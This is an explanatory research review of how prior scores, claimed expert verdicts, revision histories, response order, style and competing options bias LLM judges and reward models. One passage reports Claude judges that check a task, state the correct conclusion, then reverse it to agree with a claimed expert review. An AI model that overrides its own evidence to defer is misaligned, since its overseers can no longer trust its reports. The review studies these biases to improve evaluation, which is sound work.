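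A small shift in scores changes more acceptance decisions when many scores are close to the acceptance mark. Gemma-2-9B lost only 0.07 points on average, but its acceptance rate fell by almost 6 percentage points.

The average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual questions, but only 0.05 for code review. Scores also fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and task where the score without metadata was between 3 and 4.5, and the average change over all 60 was −0.23. This suggests that the effect isn't only due to scores near 5 having more room to fall than to rise.

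### Does the size of the old score matter?

If judges anchored as people did in the wheel of fortune experiment, a prior score of 1 would lower the new score more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this twice with GPT-4.1, each time on a single text, and the two results seem to disagree.

In their first test, on a piece of creative writing, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible token. Without metadata, the first digit of the score had a 0.926 probability of being 5 and a 0.074 probability of being 4. With metadata that included a prior score, the probability of a 4 rose to 1.000 after rounding. Prior scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9 had almost the same effect. The researchers call this pattern threshold-like, because the presence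 of the metadata matters but the size of the prior score hardly does.

They repeated the probe on three Llama models. Only the smallest showed anything similar, and its probability of a 4 changed by just 0.018. The other two models' scores hardly moved, so their lack of variation with the size of the number is not evidence of a threshold.

The second test used a summary, and here the size of the prior score did matter. GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.267 points for every extra point in the prior score, compared with 0.36 in the wheel of fortune experiment.

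The summary result also fits a simple pull, in which the judge moves a fixed fraction λ of the way from its own score s to the prior score a:

$$s' = s + \lambda\,(a - s)$$

Under this rule, the slope of s′ against a is λ, so λ is 0.267. The average prior score in the test was 2.475, and GPT-4.1's score without metadata was 4.245. The rule therefore predicts an average shift of 0.267 × (2.475 − 4.245), or −0.47. The measured shift was −0.43.

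The two tests may not conflict, because they measured different things. With metadata, the creative text scored 4.358 on average although nearly every score began with a 4, so GPT-4.1 must have written decimals such as 4.2 or 4.5. A probe of the first digit cannot show whether those decimals followed the prior score. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 treats the two texts differently.

### Reasoning first, and a warning

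Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two prompt changes on the same summary. One told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. The other warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. In the table, the slope is again the change in the new score per point of prior score, and the last column applies the simple pull rule to that slope.

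| Prompt | No metadata | With metadata | Measured shift | Slope | Shift expected from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 | −0.47 |
| Chain of thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 | −1.00 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | +0.01 |

Chain of thought increased the shift by almost half and made the new score follow the prior score about twice as closely. The simple rule also fails here, since it predicts a much larger drop than the one measured.

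With the warning, the judge's score no longer varied with the prior score, but including any prior score still lowered it. With the standard prompt, a straight line fitted to the results gives a score of about 3.4 for a prior score of 1 and about 4.2 for a prior score of 3.9. With the warning, the score is about 4.04 for both. The same judge with the same warning gave the summary 4.50 when the metadata was absent, so including any prior score lowered the result by about 0.46 points. For a prior score of 3.9, this is a much larger drop than under the standard prompt, where the fitted line is only 0.05 below the score without metadata. An experimenter who compared only different prior scores would miss this drop and conclude that the warning had removed the bias.

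The warning made the judge more lenient in general but no more independent of the metadata. It raised the score with metadata from 3.817 under the standard prompt to 4.043, and it raised the score without metadata by about the same amount. Comparing only the scores with metadata would therefore make the warning look partly effective.

### Wrong labels in a compliance system

The second experiment used 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns. Humans had labelled each sample as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had mislabelled 222 of them, and GPT-4.1 rejudged these. It corrected 21.62% of the mistakes when given no metadata and 22.97% when told only that this was a revision. When the prompt included the old wrong label, it corrected 11.26%.

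Seeing the old label roughly halved the number of corrections, but GPT-4.1 would have repeated most of the mistakes anyway. It chose the same wrong label as the classifier in 65.8% of these cases without seeing that label and in 81.5% when it saw it.

On the 219 samples that the classifier got right, GPT-4.1 without metadata was correct on 167. This brought its total to 215 out of 441, slightly below the classifier's 219, so there was little reason to prefer its label over the classifier's. The experiment also supplied only wrong labels, which can never help, so it measured the harm of showing an old verdict but not the benefit. The classifier's real label might have corrected GPT-4.1 on the 52 samples that the classifier got right and GPT-4.1 got wrong.

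The warning worked better here than on the summary. Under the standard prompt, planted wrong labels lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on 219 samples from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the planted label. GPT-4.1 switched 4.3% of its correct judgements to the planted label with the warning, compared with 10.2% under the standard prompt and 13.4% under chain of thought. On the classifier's real mistakes, however, the old label reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5% even with the warning. Chain of thought raised corrections to 36.9% without metadata, but they fell to the same 22.5% with the old label.

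### False verdicts in both directions

All the prior scores in the main experiment were low, so a judge that takes points off any resubmitted work would produce the same drop as one that moves towards the old score. Only a high prior score could distinguish the two. The prompt with the score also had an attempt number and a different layout, and no comparison prompt had an irrelevant number in the same place. Each task had a single answer, so the experiment cannot show whether a prior score changes the ranking of competing answers, which would matter most in training.

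A newer experiment fills some of these gaps for verdicts, though not for numerical scores. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied LLM judges that can run code, query databases and open files to check whether an AI agent completed its task. Each judge first assessed the agent's work three times, and the majority result counted as the judge's verdict. The researchers then repeated the process with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

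Across four judges and five datasets, the sentence overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated, as the task required. It scored the run 0.99 without the sentence, but with it, scored the run 0.70 and failed it. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

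These judges moved in both directions, so a general penalty for work that someone has already rejected cannot be the whole explanation. A false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success on four of the five datasets. Brown and colleagues also included a control that the prior-score experiment lacked. A note that named a reviewer but made no claim affected Sonnet 4.6 about as much as an irrelevant note of equal length, so the content of the claim mattered. Claims had more effect when they were worded more confidently. The effect was largest when the claim was attributed to a domain expert and smallest when it was attributed to an earlier LLM judge.

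The two Claude judges' most common failure was to investigate properly, state the correct conclusion and then override it to agree with the expert. A panel of language models classified 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus 4.7's this way. Both judges also deferred to the expert more often on runs where they took more steps. Brown and colleagues infer that telling them to investigate more won't help, but the correlations are only about 0.2, and difficult cases probably both need more steps and leave more room for doubt.

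The extra sentence always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was true whenever that verdict was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 switched its verdict in 30% of the cases where the sentence was true and 18% of those where it was false. The evidence therefore seems to have somewhat influenced whether the judge switched, although verdicts that start out wrong may also be less firm. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful switches from 18% to 5% and helpful ones from 30% to 12%.

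### When the earlier draft is visible

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which the judges, unlike those above, read an earlier draft of the work. The test measured "refinement-aware bias", the difference between a refined answer's score when shown alone and its score when shown with its revision history. It used 500 questions and six LLM judges, all of them models that are now old.

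| Judge | Refined answer alone | With its history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2-72B | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |

The differences are small, two of the six are negative, and they average almost zero. This doesn't support the claim by Ye and colleagues that judges consistently scored refined answers higher. Their error rate doesn't show which differences are negative, because it takes the absolute value of the relative difference between the two average scores. And because it is calculated from averages, large shifts in the scores of individual answers could cancel out.

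Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because a revision history shows the judge what the writer fixed, and that may be a good reason to change a score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a cleaner test that appends a sentence saying the response has been carefully revised. The sentence adds nothing to the answer, so any systematic change in the score is an error.

A weak earlier draft might also raise the next score, even as a low earlier score reduces it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of past cases and their recorded outcomes separately, and found that the two pushed an LLM's decisions in opposite directions. The facts produced contrast, which the paper compares with a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which LLMs gave documents lower relevance scores after judging highly relevant ones. The parallel with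 revision is loose, because the earlier items were different cases or documents, not drafts of the text being judged. But if the same happens in a revision loop, the effects of the old draft and its score could partly cancel, and a test that shows the model both together might find little change.

### Peer reviewers who revise their own scores

Reviewers of scientific papers are often in the same situation as a judge in a revision loop. They score a paper, read a reply that corrects a misunderstanding, and then decide whether to change the score. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of this with 108 computer science researchers.

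Participants all reviewed the same invented paper, whose main result appeared in an animated chart. The control group saw the animation. The other group saw only its first frame, which made the result look much weaker. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page, and invited them to revise. The reviewers had no reason to hold the fault against the paper's authors, so without anchoring, their revised scores should have matched the control group's.

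| Score | First score | Revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The Evaluation score, which covers how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions, recovered completely, and the overall score closed three quarters of the gap. Liu and colleagues compared the groups using A, the probability that a random score from the control group is higher than a random revised score, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference. A was 0.50 for the overall score and 0.49 for Evaluation, so they found no significant evidence of anchoring.

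That doesn't establish that reviewers don't anchor. For the overall score, the 95% interval for A runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which includes the value before any revision, 0.59. The trial therefore cannot rule out a lasting difference as large as the original one. The Evaluation result is more informative because its interval, 0.38 to 0.59, excludes the original value of 0.64.

Reviewers in the trial started from a score they had chosen themselves and then saw clear new evidence that it was too low, while GPT-4.1 and the other LLM judges received someone else's score and no new evidence. So the results don't show that people resist anchoring better than LLM judges do.

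### Trained reward models

How far an earlier draft or score can sway a scalar reward model depends partly on how much the model uses the conversation. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Lost in the Context* for a model they trained from Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies. They deleted more and more of the conversation, starting from the beginning, and checked how often the model still ranked the preferred reply first.

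| Share of the conversation deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept about five sixths of its advantage over guessing when it had only the last tenth of the conversation. Dou and colleagues also edited some conversations by hand so that a good reply no longer suited them, and the model still gave the reply a fairly high reward. They treat this as a defect, because a reward model should detect when a reply doesn't fit. It would give some protection against anchoring, since a draft or a score in the early turns cannot affect a model that ignores those turns.

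That protection may not hold, for two reasons. In HH-RLHF, the information needed to judge a reply tends to come near the end of the conversation, and the deletion left that part intact. In a revision loop, the old score would probably also be near the end, just before the new draft.

The other reason is that accuracy is a poor measure of how much scores move. An offset doesn't change it, and neither do reversals that cancel out. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, removing the agent's written reasoning from the record lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points but reversed 11.6% of the verdicts. These figures imply that about 6.7% of the verdicts went from right to wrong and 4.9% from wrong to right.

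In the benchmark's experiments, removing the record of actions as well changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. An evaluation can thus depend heavily on earlier steps, but a list of what the agent did is legitimate evidence about whether it succeeded, so this dependence isn't anchoring.

Raw scores seem to vary with prompt length. *Poolwise* (2026) compared the scores that 17 released reward models gave to responses after longer and shorter prompts. With single-turn prompts, every model gave lower scores after longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings of helpfulness hardly differed. With multi-turn conversations included, which made up most of the longer half, the gap was 0.21 to 0.73 standard deviations. Part of the gap comes from the responses themselves, since a substantial difference remained when they all followed the same generic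 prompt. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat the deletion experiment as proof that context leaves scores unchanged.

The strongest evidence that irrelevant words can sway a trained reward model comes from an experiment that added words to the response itself. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Reddit answers to people seeking advice, with preferences inferred from upvotes. Each model read both answers in one input and produced a score, and the researchers compared the scores for the two possible orders. They then put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." in front of an answer.

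A model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on legal advice scored an answer with this sentence higher than the identical answer without it 98.8% of the time. That figure exaggerates the effect, because even a tiny difference in score decides the winner when the answers are otherwise identical. Accuracy on pairs of different answers is a better measure. It was 79% without the sentence, fell by 18 percentage points when the sentence came before the worse answer, and rose by 9 points when it came before the better one. When the sentence came before both, accuracy changed by only 0.1 points.

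The bias seems to come from the preference data. The pretrained models favoured different identity sentences before they were trained on this data, and all favoured the same ones afterwards. Adding random identity sentences to the training pairs made accuracy much less sensitive to them, with little loss of overall accuracy.

An identity sentence is not a reference response, so this is not anchoring in the strict sense. But the near-zero result for a shared sentence suggests that a shared draft history may mostly shift all the scores by the same amount, with little effect on the ranking. The shift would not cancel out when only one of the answers opens by saying it is an improved version. Kumar and colleagues note that their method works for any change to the text, so the same experiment could test a claim of revision instead of the identity sentence.

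## Does a competing response change the score of the one beside it?

LLM judges give style more weight when they compare two responses than when they grade each one alone, but they also tend to be more accurate on ordinary pairs when they compare. A third response can shift the choice between the other two, although the shift was small in the best-controlled test on written answers. Nearly all of this evidence comes from LLM judges, or from models choosing among products, job candidates and labels, rather than from trained reward models.

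### Can one quality per response explain the verdicts?

A pairwise verdict depends on both responses by design, so the question is whether giving each response one fixed quality score could produce all the verdicts.

The Bradley-Terry model provides a test. Its log-odds are differences in quality, so if responses a and b both face a reference r, the quality of r cancels:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(a \succ b) = \operatorname{logit} P(a \succ r) - \operatorname{logit} P(b \succ r)$$

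Suppose response a beats response r with probability 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1), and response b beats r with probability 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1). The odds that a beats b should then be 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.73. If a judge's preference for a over b differs systematically from 0.73, its verdicts depend on the pairing as well as on the responses. The extreme case is a cycle, where a beats b, b beats r and r beats a. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found inconsistencies of this kind in 10.8% of samples with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama-3-70B.

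The test is reliable only if it is run on one prompt at a time. In the invented example below, the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly on every prompt, but the reference is weak on half the prompts and strong on the rest.

| Probability that | Weak reference | Strong reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats r | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| b beats r | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| a beats b | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

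The formula predicts from the averages that a beats b with probability 0.61. The true probability is 0.73, so a judge with no context effect would seem to have one.

### Human voters fail the test too

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, ran the test on 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models. In votes between two versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For two sizes of the same model, the factor was 1.26. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

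One explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and faults, so the few remaining differences settle the vote. If each answer's perceived quality contains some random error, and the errors for two answers have correlation ρ, then the shared part cancels in a direct comparison. Relative to pairs with uncorrelated errors, the vote becomes more decisive by a factor of

$$k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

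A factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47.

On this account, the better answer still wins when verdicts depart from the model, and comparing two answers directly gives better evidence than comparing each with a third. Failing the consistency test therefore shows that verdicts depend on context, but not that they are wrong.

The Arena scores also average over many prompts and voters, so part of the effect could arise as it does in the invented example. The effect remained when Bakshi and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics and scored each model separately on each topic, but each topic still covers many different prompts.

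It is unclear whether reward models inherit the problem. Their training data often mixes pairs of responses from the same model, which are the closest responses get to near-copies, with pairs from different models. A scalar reward model gives each response one score, so it cannot make its predictions more decisive for same-model pairs. In a set of human preferences between summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that same-model pairs were 1.17 times as decisive as others, but the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone.

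### Style counts for more in a comparison

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether comparison makes LLM judges easier to distract. They had four judges from the Llama and Qwen families choose the better of two existing answers to MT-Bench questions. Another language model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, to use denser and more elaborate language, or to be exceptionally polite and agreeable. They told it to change only the tone and leave any factual mistakes in place. The judges then compared the pair again.

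When judges compared the two answers side by side, the rewritten answer now won in about 35% of pairs. When the same judges graded each answer alone from 1 to 7, and the higher grade decided the winner, they flipped only about 9% of preferences. The figures hardly varied between the three styles, and every judge flipped at least three times as often when comparing answers as when grading them alone.

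Tripathi and colleagues attribute the gap to the format, since a comparison amplifies small differences in tone. But some of the flips may be justified, because the rewriting model was newer than the models that wrote the answers and may have improved them. MT-Bench has no objective standard that rules this out. Rewriting the answers without changing their tone would have shown how many flips came from rewriting alone.

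Another experiment in the paper avoids this difficulty by having judges assess only whether a response follows formatting instructions, which a program can check. Both responses in each pair followed all the instructions, so the right verdict was a tie. Judges who graded the responses separately gave equal scores to between 85% and 93% of pairs. When they compared the two responses, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although the prompt allowed ties and told them to consider only the format.

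Some of this contrast arises because grades are coarse. If an assertive tone adds a fifth of a point to a judge's assessment, a whole-number grade usually won't change, but the judge will always pick the assertive response when forced to choose between two otherwise equal ones. (The paper describes averaging the possible grades weighted by their probabilities, which should rarely give exact ties, so the scores may have been rounded.) A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge ignores style.

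Stronger evidence comes from pairs in which one response broke at least one of three formatting instructions. Comparing the two responses directly and grading them separately both usually identified the better one. After the researchers made the faulty response more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when that response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate grades barely changed.

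### When comparing helps

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found the same weakness but also a large advantage. They used 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it, and 1,131 human judgements of ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

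| Judge | Adversarial, graded alone | Adversarial, compared | Ordinary, graded alone | Ordinary, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparing responses side by side lowered every judge's accuracy on the adversarial pairs and raised it on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below chance when it compared adversarial pairs, so it must have chosen the flawed response more often than the better one. GPT-4o's accuracy on these pairs fell the least, by under 2 percentage points.

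Whole-number grades might explain the poor results for ordinary answers graded alone, since two answers with the same grade count as a tie. Jeong and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 358 ordinary chat pairs without ties, using finer scores computed from the probabilities of the grades. Comparison still did better than grading alone for all four judges, by 4 to 12 points.

Comparing two responses side by side can mislead a judge model. In one case, the prompt was for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One response listed self-driving cars, voice assistants and several medical and financial uses, while the other described a single robotic vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the list for its breadth when it compared the two, but when it critiqued each response separately, its critiques mentioned that the prompt was for one example. Writing separate critiques before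 comparing raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%.

Judges often choose the wrong response even after correctly describing its weaknesses. Jeong and colleagues read the reasoning behind 100 wrong verdicts and found this in 64 of them.

Both sets of results fit the explanation that a comparison makes differences between responses easier to notice. That helps when the most visible difference reflects quality, but hurts with adversarial pairs, which are chosen so that it doesn't. The results for adversarial pairs therefore don't justify avoiding comparisons in general.

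The most relevant result for reward models comes from Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to evaluate responses. It scored 48.9% on the adversarial pairs when it graded each response alone and 39.2% when it compared the two. Its training evidently didn't remove the weakness, but a result from one small 2024 model is weak evidence about other models.

Newer judges can still prefer one presentation over another when the content is the same. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) used pairs in which one answer had citation-like additions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the additions 85.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Claude and 47.2% for DeepSeek. Length alone didn't explain the preference, since adding only source labels had one of the strongest effects. These results show that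 the bias varies greatly between judges, but they don't show whether the pairwise format causes it.

### When the slot looks like the reference

Position bias, the influence of response order on scores, is easy to mistake for an effect of the reference if the reference always appears in the same position.

In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, suppose the judge also adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the response shown first. The reference r always comes first when it is compared with a or b.

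| Comparison | No position bias | Bias towards the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| a beats r, with r first | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| b beats r, with r first | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| a beats b, with a first | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| a beats b, with b first | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Response b now appears slightly worse than the reference because the reference is in the first slot, where any text would have had the same effect. A researcher might mistake this for a contrast effect, in which the reference makes other responses look bad. The bias subtracts the same amount from a and b, so comparing each with r still predicts 0.73 for a against b. The direct comparison gives 0.81 or 0.62 depending on the order, so the judge seems to fail the consistency test.

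Averaging the log-odds over both orders recovers 0.73 exactly in this example because the bias is constant. But if the judge sometimes picks a slot regardless of content, those lapses pull the options' shares closer together even after averaging, as Bakshi and colleagues point out. Position bias can also depend on what the responses contain. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* used separate controls to distinguish a general order bias from one linked to the citations.

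Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their tests partly because those models have a large position bias. They averaged the other judges' verdicts over both orders of the responses, so a fixed preference for one position is unlikely to explain the 35% flip rate they found.

### What a third option does

With three or more options, the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model is Luce's choice axiom. It gives each option a strength v and sets the probability of choosing a from a set S to

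$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{v_a}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

The ratio of the probabilities of a and b is then v_a / v_b, whatever else is in the set. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

People don't always choose this way, and violating independence isn't always an error. *RLHF and IIA* (2023), which examines this assumption in models of human preference, gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally likely, adding "feline" should leave "dog" at one half and split the other half between "cat" and "feline", since they mean the same animal. The axiom instead gives each word one third, because it keeps the odds between "dog" and "cat" unchanged.

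The decoy effect is harder to defend. Suppose two options have different strengths, and a third, the decoy, is worse in every respect than one of them but not than the other. Nobody should choose the decoy, but in many experiments, adding it makes people choose the option that clearly beats it more often.

Early tests on language models gave mixed results. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose between products with a price and a quality rating, then measured how adding a decoy changed the share choosing the product it was meant to favour. Across seven models and two versions of the test, nine of the 14 average changes were negative, the opposite of the human effect. The largest rise, 24 percentage points, came from an instruction-tuned Mistral model.

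A year later, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found a more consistent effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the models had to hire a nurse for a job in which two skills were equally important. One candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the other had the reverse. A third candidate, the decoy, had two and five years, so it was worse than the first candidate on both skills but had more patient care experience than the second. Adding the decoy made the models choose the first candidate more often. The effect appeared in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five for GPT-4, and it persisted when the prompt warned against it. The order of candidates also strongly influenced the models' choices, so the researchers averaged over all six orders.

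These models are old, but newer ones still respond to irrelevant context. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) found in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* that the framing of a purchase shifted the product choices of all 12 models they tested, though they did not vary the set of options.

### A pre-registered test

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made the most careful measurement of a third option's effect, in an experiment on labels. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before collecting the data.

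For each text, such as a customer's message to a bank, they measured the log-odds between the correct label and its strongest wrong rival. Then they added a third label and measured how the log-odds shifted, using only texts where the first two labels had each received at least 5% of the probability, about a quarter of the total. The table covers the two main datasets. The typical shift is a root mean square, which ignores direction, with run-to-run variation subtracted. A positive average means the odds moved towards the correct label.

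| Added label | Typical shift in log-odds | Average shift when listed last |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 to 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random, from the same dataset | 0.20 to 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26 to 0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24 to 0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43 to 0.52 | +0.36 |

A shift of 0.2 moves an even choice to 55%, and a shift of 0.52 moves it to 63%. Labels similar to the wrong answer took probability away from that answer, which is the opposite of the decoy effect.

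Adding the paraphrase caused the biggest shift, which is also the easiest to justify. The paraphrase took most of its probability from the label it paraphrased, as "feline" should take from "cat". The correct label's probability therefore fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 0.49. The unrelated label is stronger evidence of a fault, because it received at most 0.1% of the probability and still changed the odds between the other two labels.

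Adding one label rarely changed the top choice and barely affected accuracy. Across the banking dataset, the top choice changed in 5% to 6% of cases for most added labels and in 15% for the paraphrase, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated the question. With 255 options, mostly unrelated to the subject, the typical shift grew to about 1.0 and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

Rajput and colleagues ran two other models for comparison. Log-odds shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 in a model that scores each option separately, but by 0.70 to 1.10 in a small Qwen model that read the whole list in its prompt. This supports the idea that the input format determines whether one option can influence another. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label also removed the dependence, but Jev then chose the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. Presenting the options together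 made the choice more accurate, as it did for ordinary answers in *The Comparative Trap*.

### A third written answer

Two experiments tested LLM judges on actual responses. In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues had Llama-3 judges rank responses A and B alongside a third response, then replaced the third response. The order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter judge. When the third response was listed first, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. The appendix gives no reversal rate for repeating the same question, so some of the reversals may be random.

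Bakshi and colleagues used a more controlled design with four judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each judge chose the best of three answers. One came from a model such as Llama 3.1 70B, and another from an unrelated model. The third came from either a near-copy of the first model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, or another unrelated model of similar strength.

If a near-copy takes votes mainly from the answer it resembles, adding the near-copy should help the unrelated answer against that one. In data pooled over 200 prompts, the unrelated answer's log-odds against the resembled answer rose by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which would move an even choice to 52.5%. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average rise was only 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09), though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect of 0.12. Much of the pooled effect may therefore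 come from related models being strong and weak on the same prompts.

The small shifts don't necessarily contradict the reversal rates of 7% to 17%. If A and B are almost equally good, a tiny change is enough to reverse their order, and a count of reversals doesn't show how close they were.

### From products and labels to reward models

A scalar reward model that reads one response at a time automatically satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The evidence on third options is therefore relevant mainly to generative reward models that read several responses together, such as DeepSeek-GRM. The experiments on style and position apply more widely, to any reward model that compares pairs.

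Experiments on choices among products and job candidates are a poor guide to the size of any effect. They describe each option with two numbers, the experimenter balances the main options so that neither is clearly better, and the decoy is obviously worse. Written responses differ in many ways at once, and it is rarely so obvious that one is worse than another in every respect.

Choosing among labels also differs from scoring responses because Jev's probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability a new label gets must come from the others. A reward model that gives each response its own score has no such fixed total, so adding a near-copy of a response need not lower the original's score. An unrelated response could still shift the scores, as an unrelated label shifts Jev's probabilities, since that shift seems to come from reading the options together rather than from dividing a fixed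 total.

The closest thing to a decoy in reward modelling is probably a flawed near-copy of another response. When a language model produces several responses to one prompt, one may repeat another's argument but add a mistake. If the flawed version makes the sound one look better than a third response with a different approach, the reward model will favour the repeated argument partly because it appeared twice. None of these experiments tested this on a trained reward model, and Rajput and colleagues list preference tasks and decoys among their future work.

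## How do reference responses enter the reward used in training?

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, but a pairwise reward model only picks the better of two. Most training methods that use such a model therefore give it a reference response to compare with each sample, and convert the result into a reward. The reference may be the policy's own most likely answer, another sample from the same batch, or a response generated before training began. Other methods score the reference separately and subtract its score from the sample's, so the reward model never processes the two texts together.

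Researchers have tested most of these methods with trained reward models, not LLM judges. But they compared the quality of the finished policies, so their results don't show how far a reference shifted the score of any one response.

### A probability as the reward

The most direct method uses the probability that the sampled response beats the reference. It takes four steps:

1. The policy samples a response to the prompt.
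2. The policy writes a reference response to the same prompt by greedy decoding, which means choosing the most probable token at every step.
3. A generative reward model reads the prompt and both responses, labelled A and B, in one input.
4. The training program looks up the probability of the sample's label and uses it as the reward.

Wang and colleagues trained policies this way with GRAM, averaging over both orders:

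$$r(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{A} \mid y \text{ shown first}) + P(\text{B} \mid y \text{ shown second})\big]$$

A sample that beats the reference with probability 0.7 when shown first and 0.6 when shown second gets a reward of 0.65, the average of the two. A sample identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5, even if the model is biased toward one position, as long as the probabilities of A and B sum to 1.

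The reward therefore measures a response against the policy's current ability. As the policy improves, its greedy response improves too, so a response that received 0.7 early in training may receive only 0.5 later. The average reward can stay flat while the policy gets much better.

Wang and colleagues used GRAM to train a Llama-3.1-8B policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. GPT-4 then compared the policy's answers with those of a baseline system. The length-corrected win rate rose from 3.1% before reinforcement learning to 11.1% with GRAM, compared with 5.8% with an ordinary generative reward model and 4.1% with a scalar one.

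The GRAM paper suggests that rewarding a response for how much better it is than a reference works better than rewarding its quality alone, but these results don't isolate that effect. The ordinary generative model also needs a reference, so GRAM probably outperforms it because of how GRAM was trained. The scalar model doesn't use a reference, but it also has a different architecture, so comparing it with GRAM can't separate the effects of the two differences.

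Probabilities also make poor rewards when the reward model reasons before its verdict. Once it has written that response A is better, the label A is nearly certain, so the reward is close to 1 whether A is slightly better or far better. In RRC, a later project by largely the same team, Wang and colleagues call this probability collapse and add that the probability reflects the model's confidence, which may not match the difference in quality.

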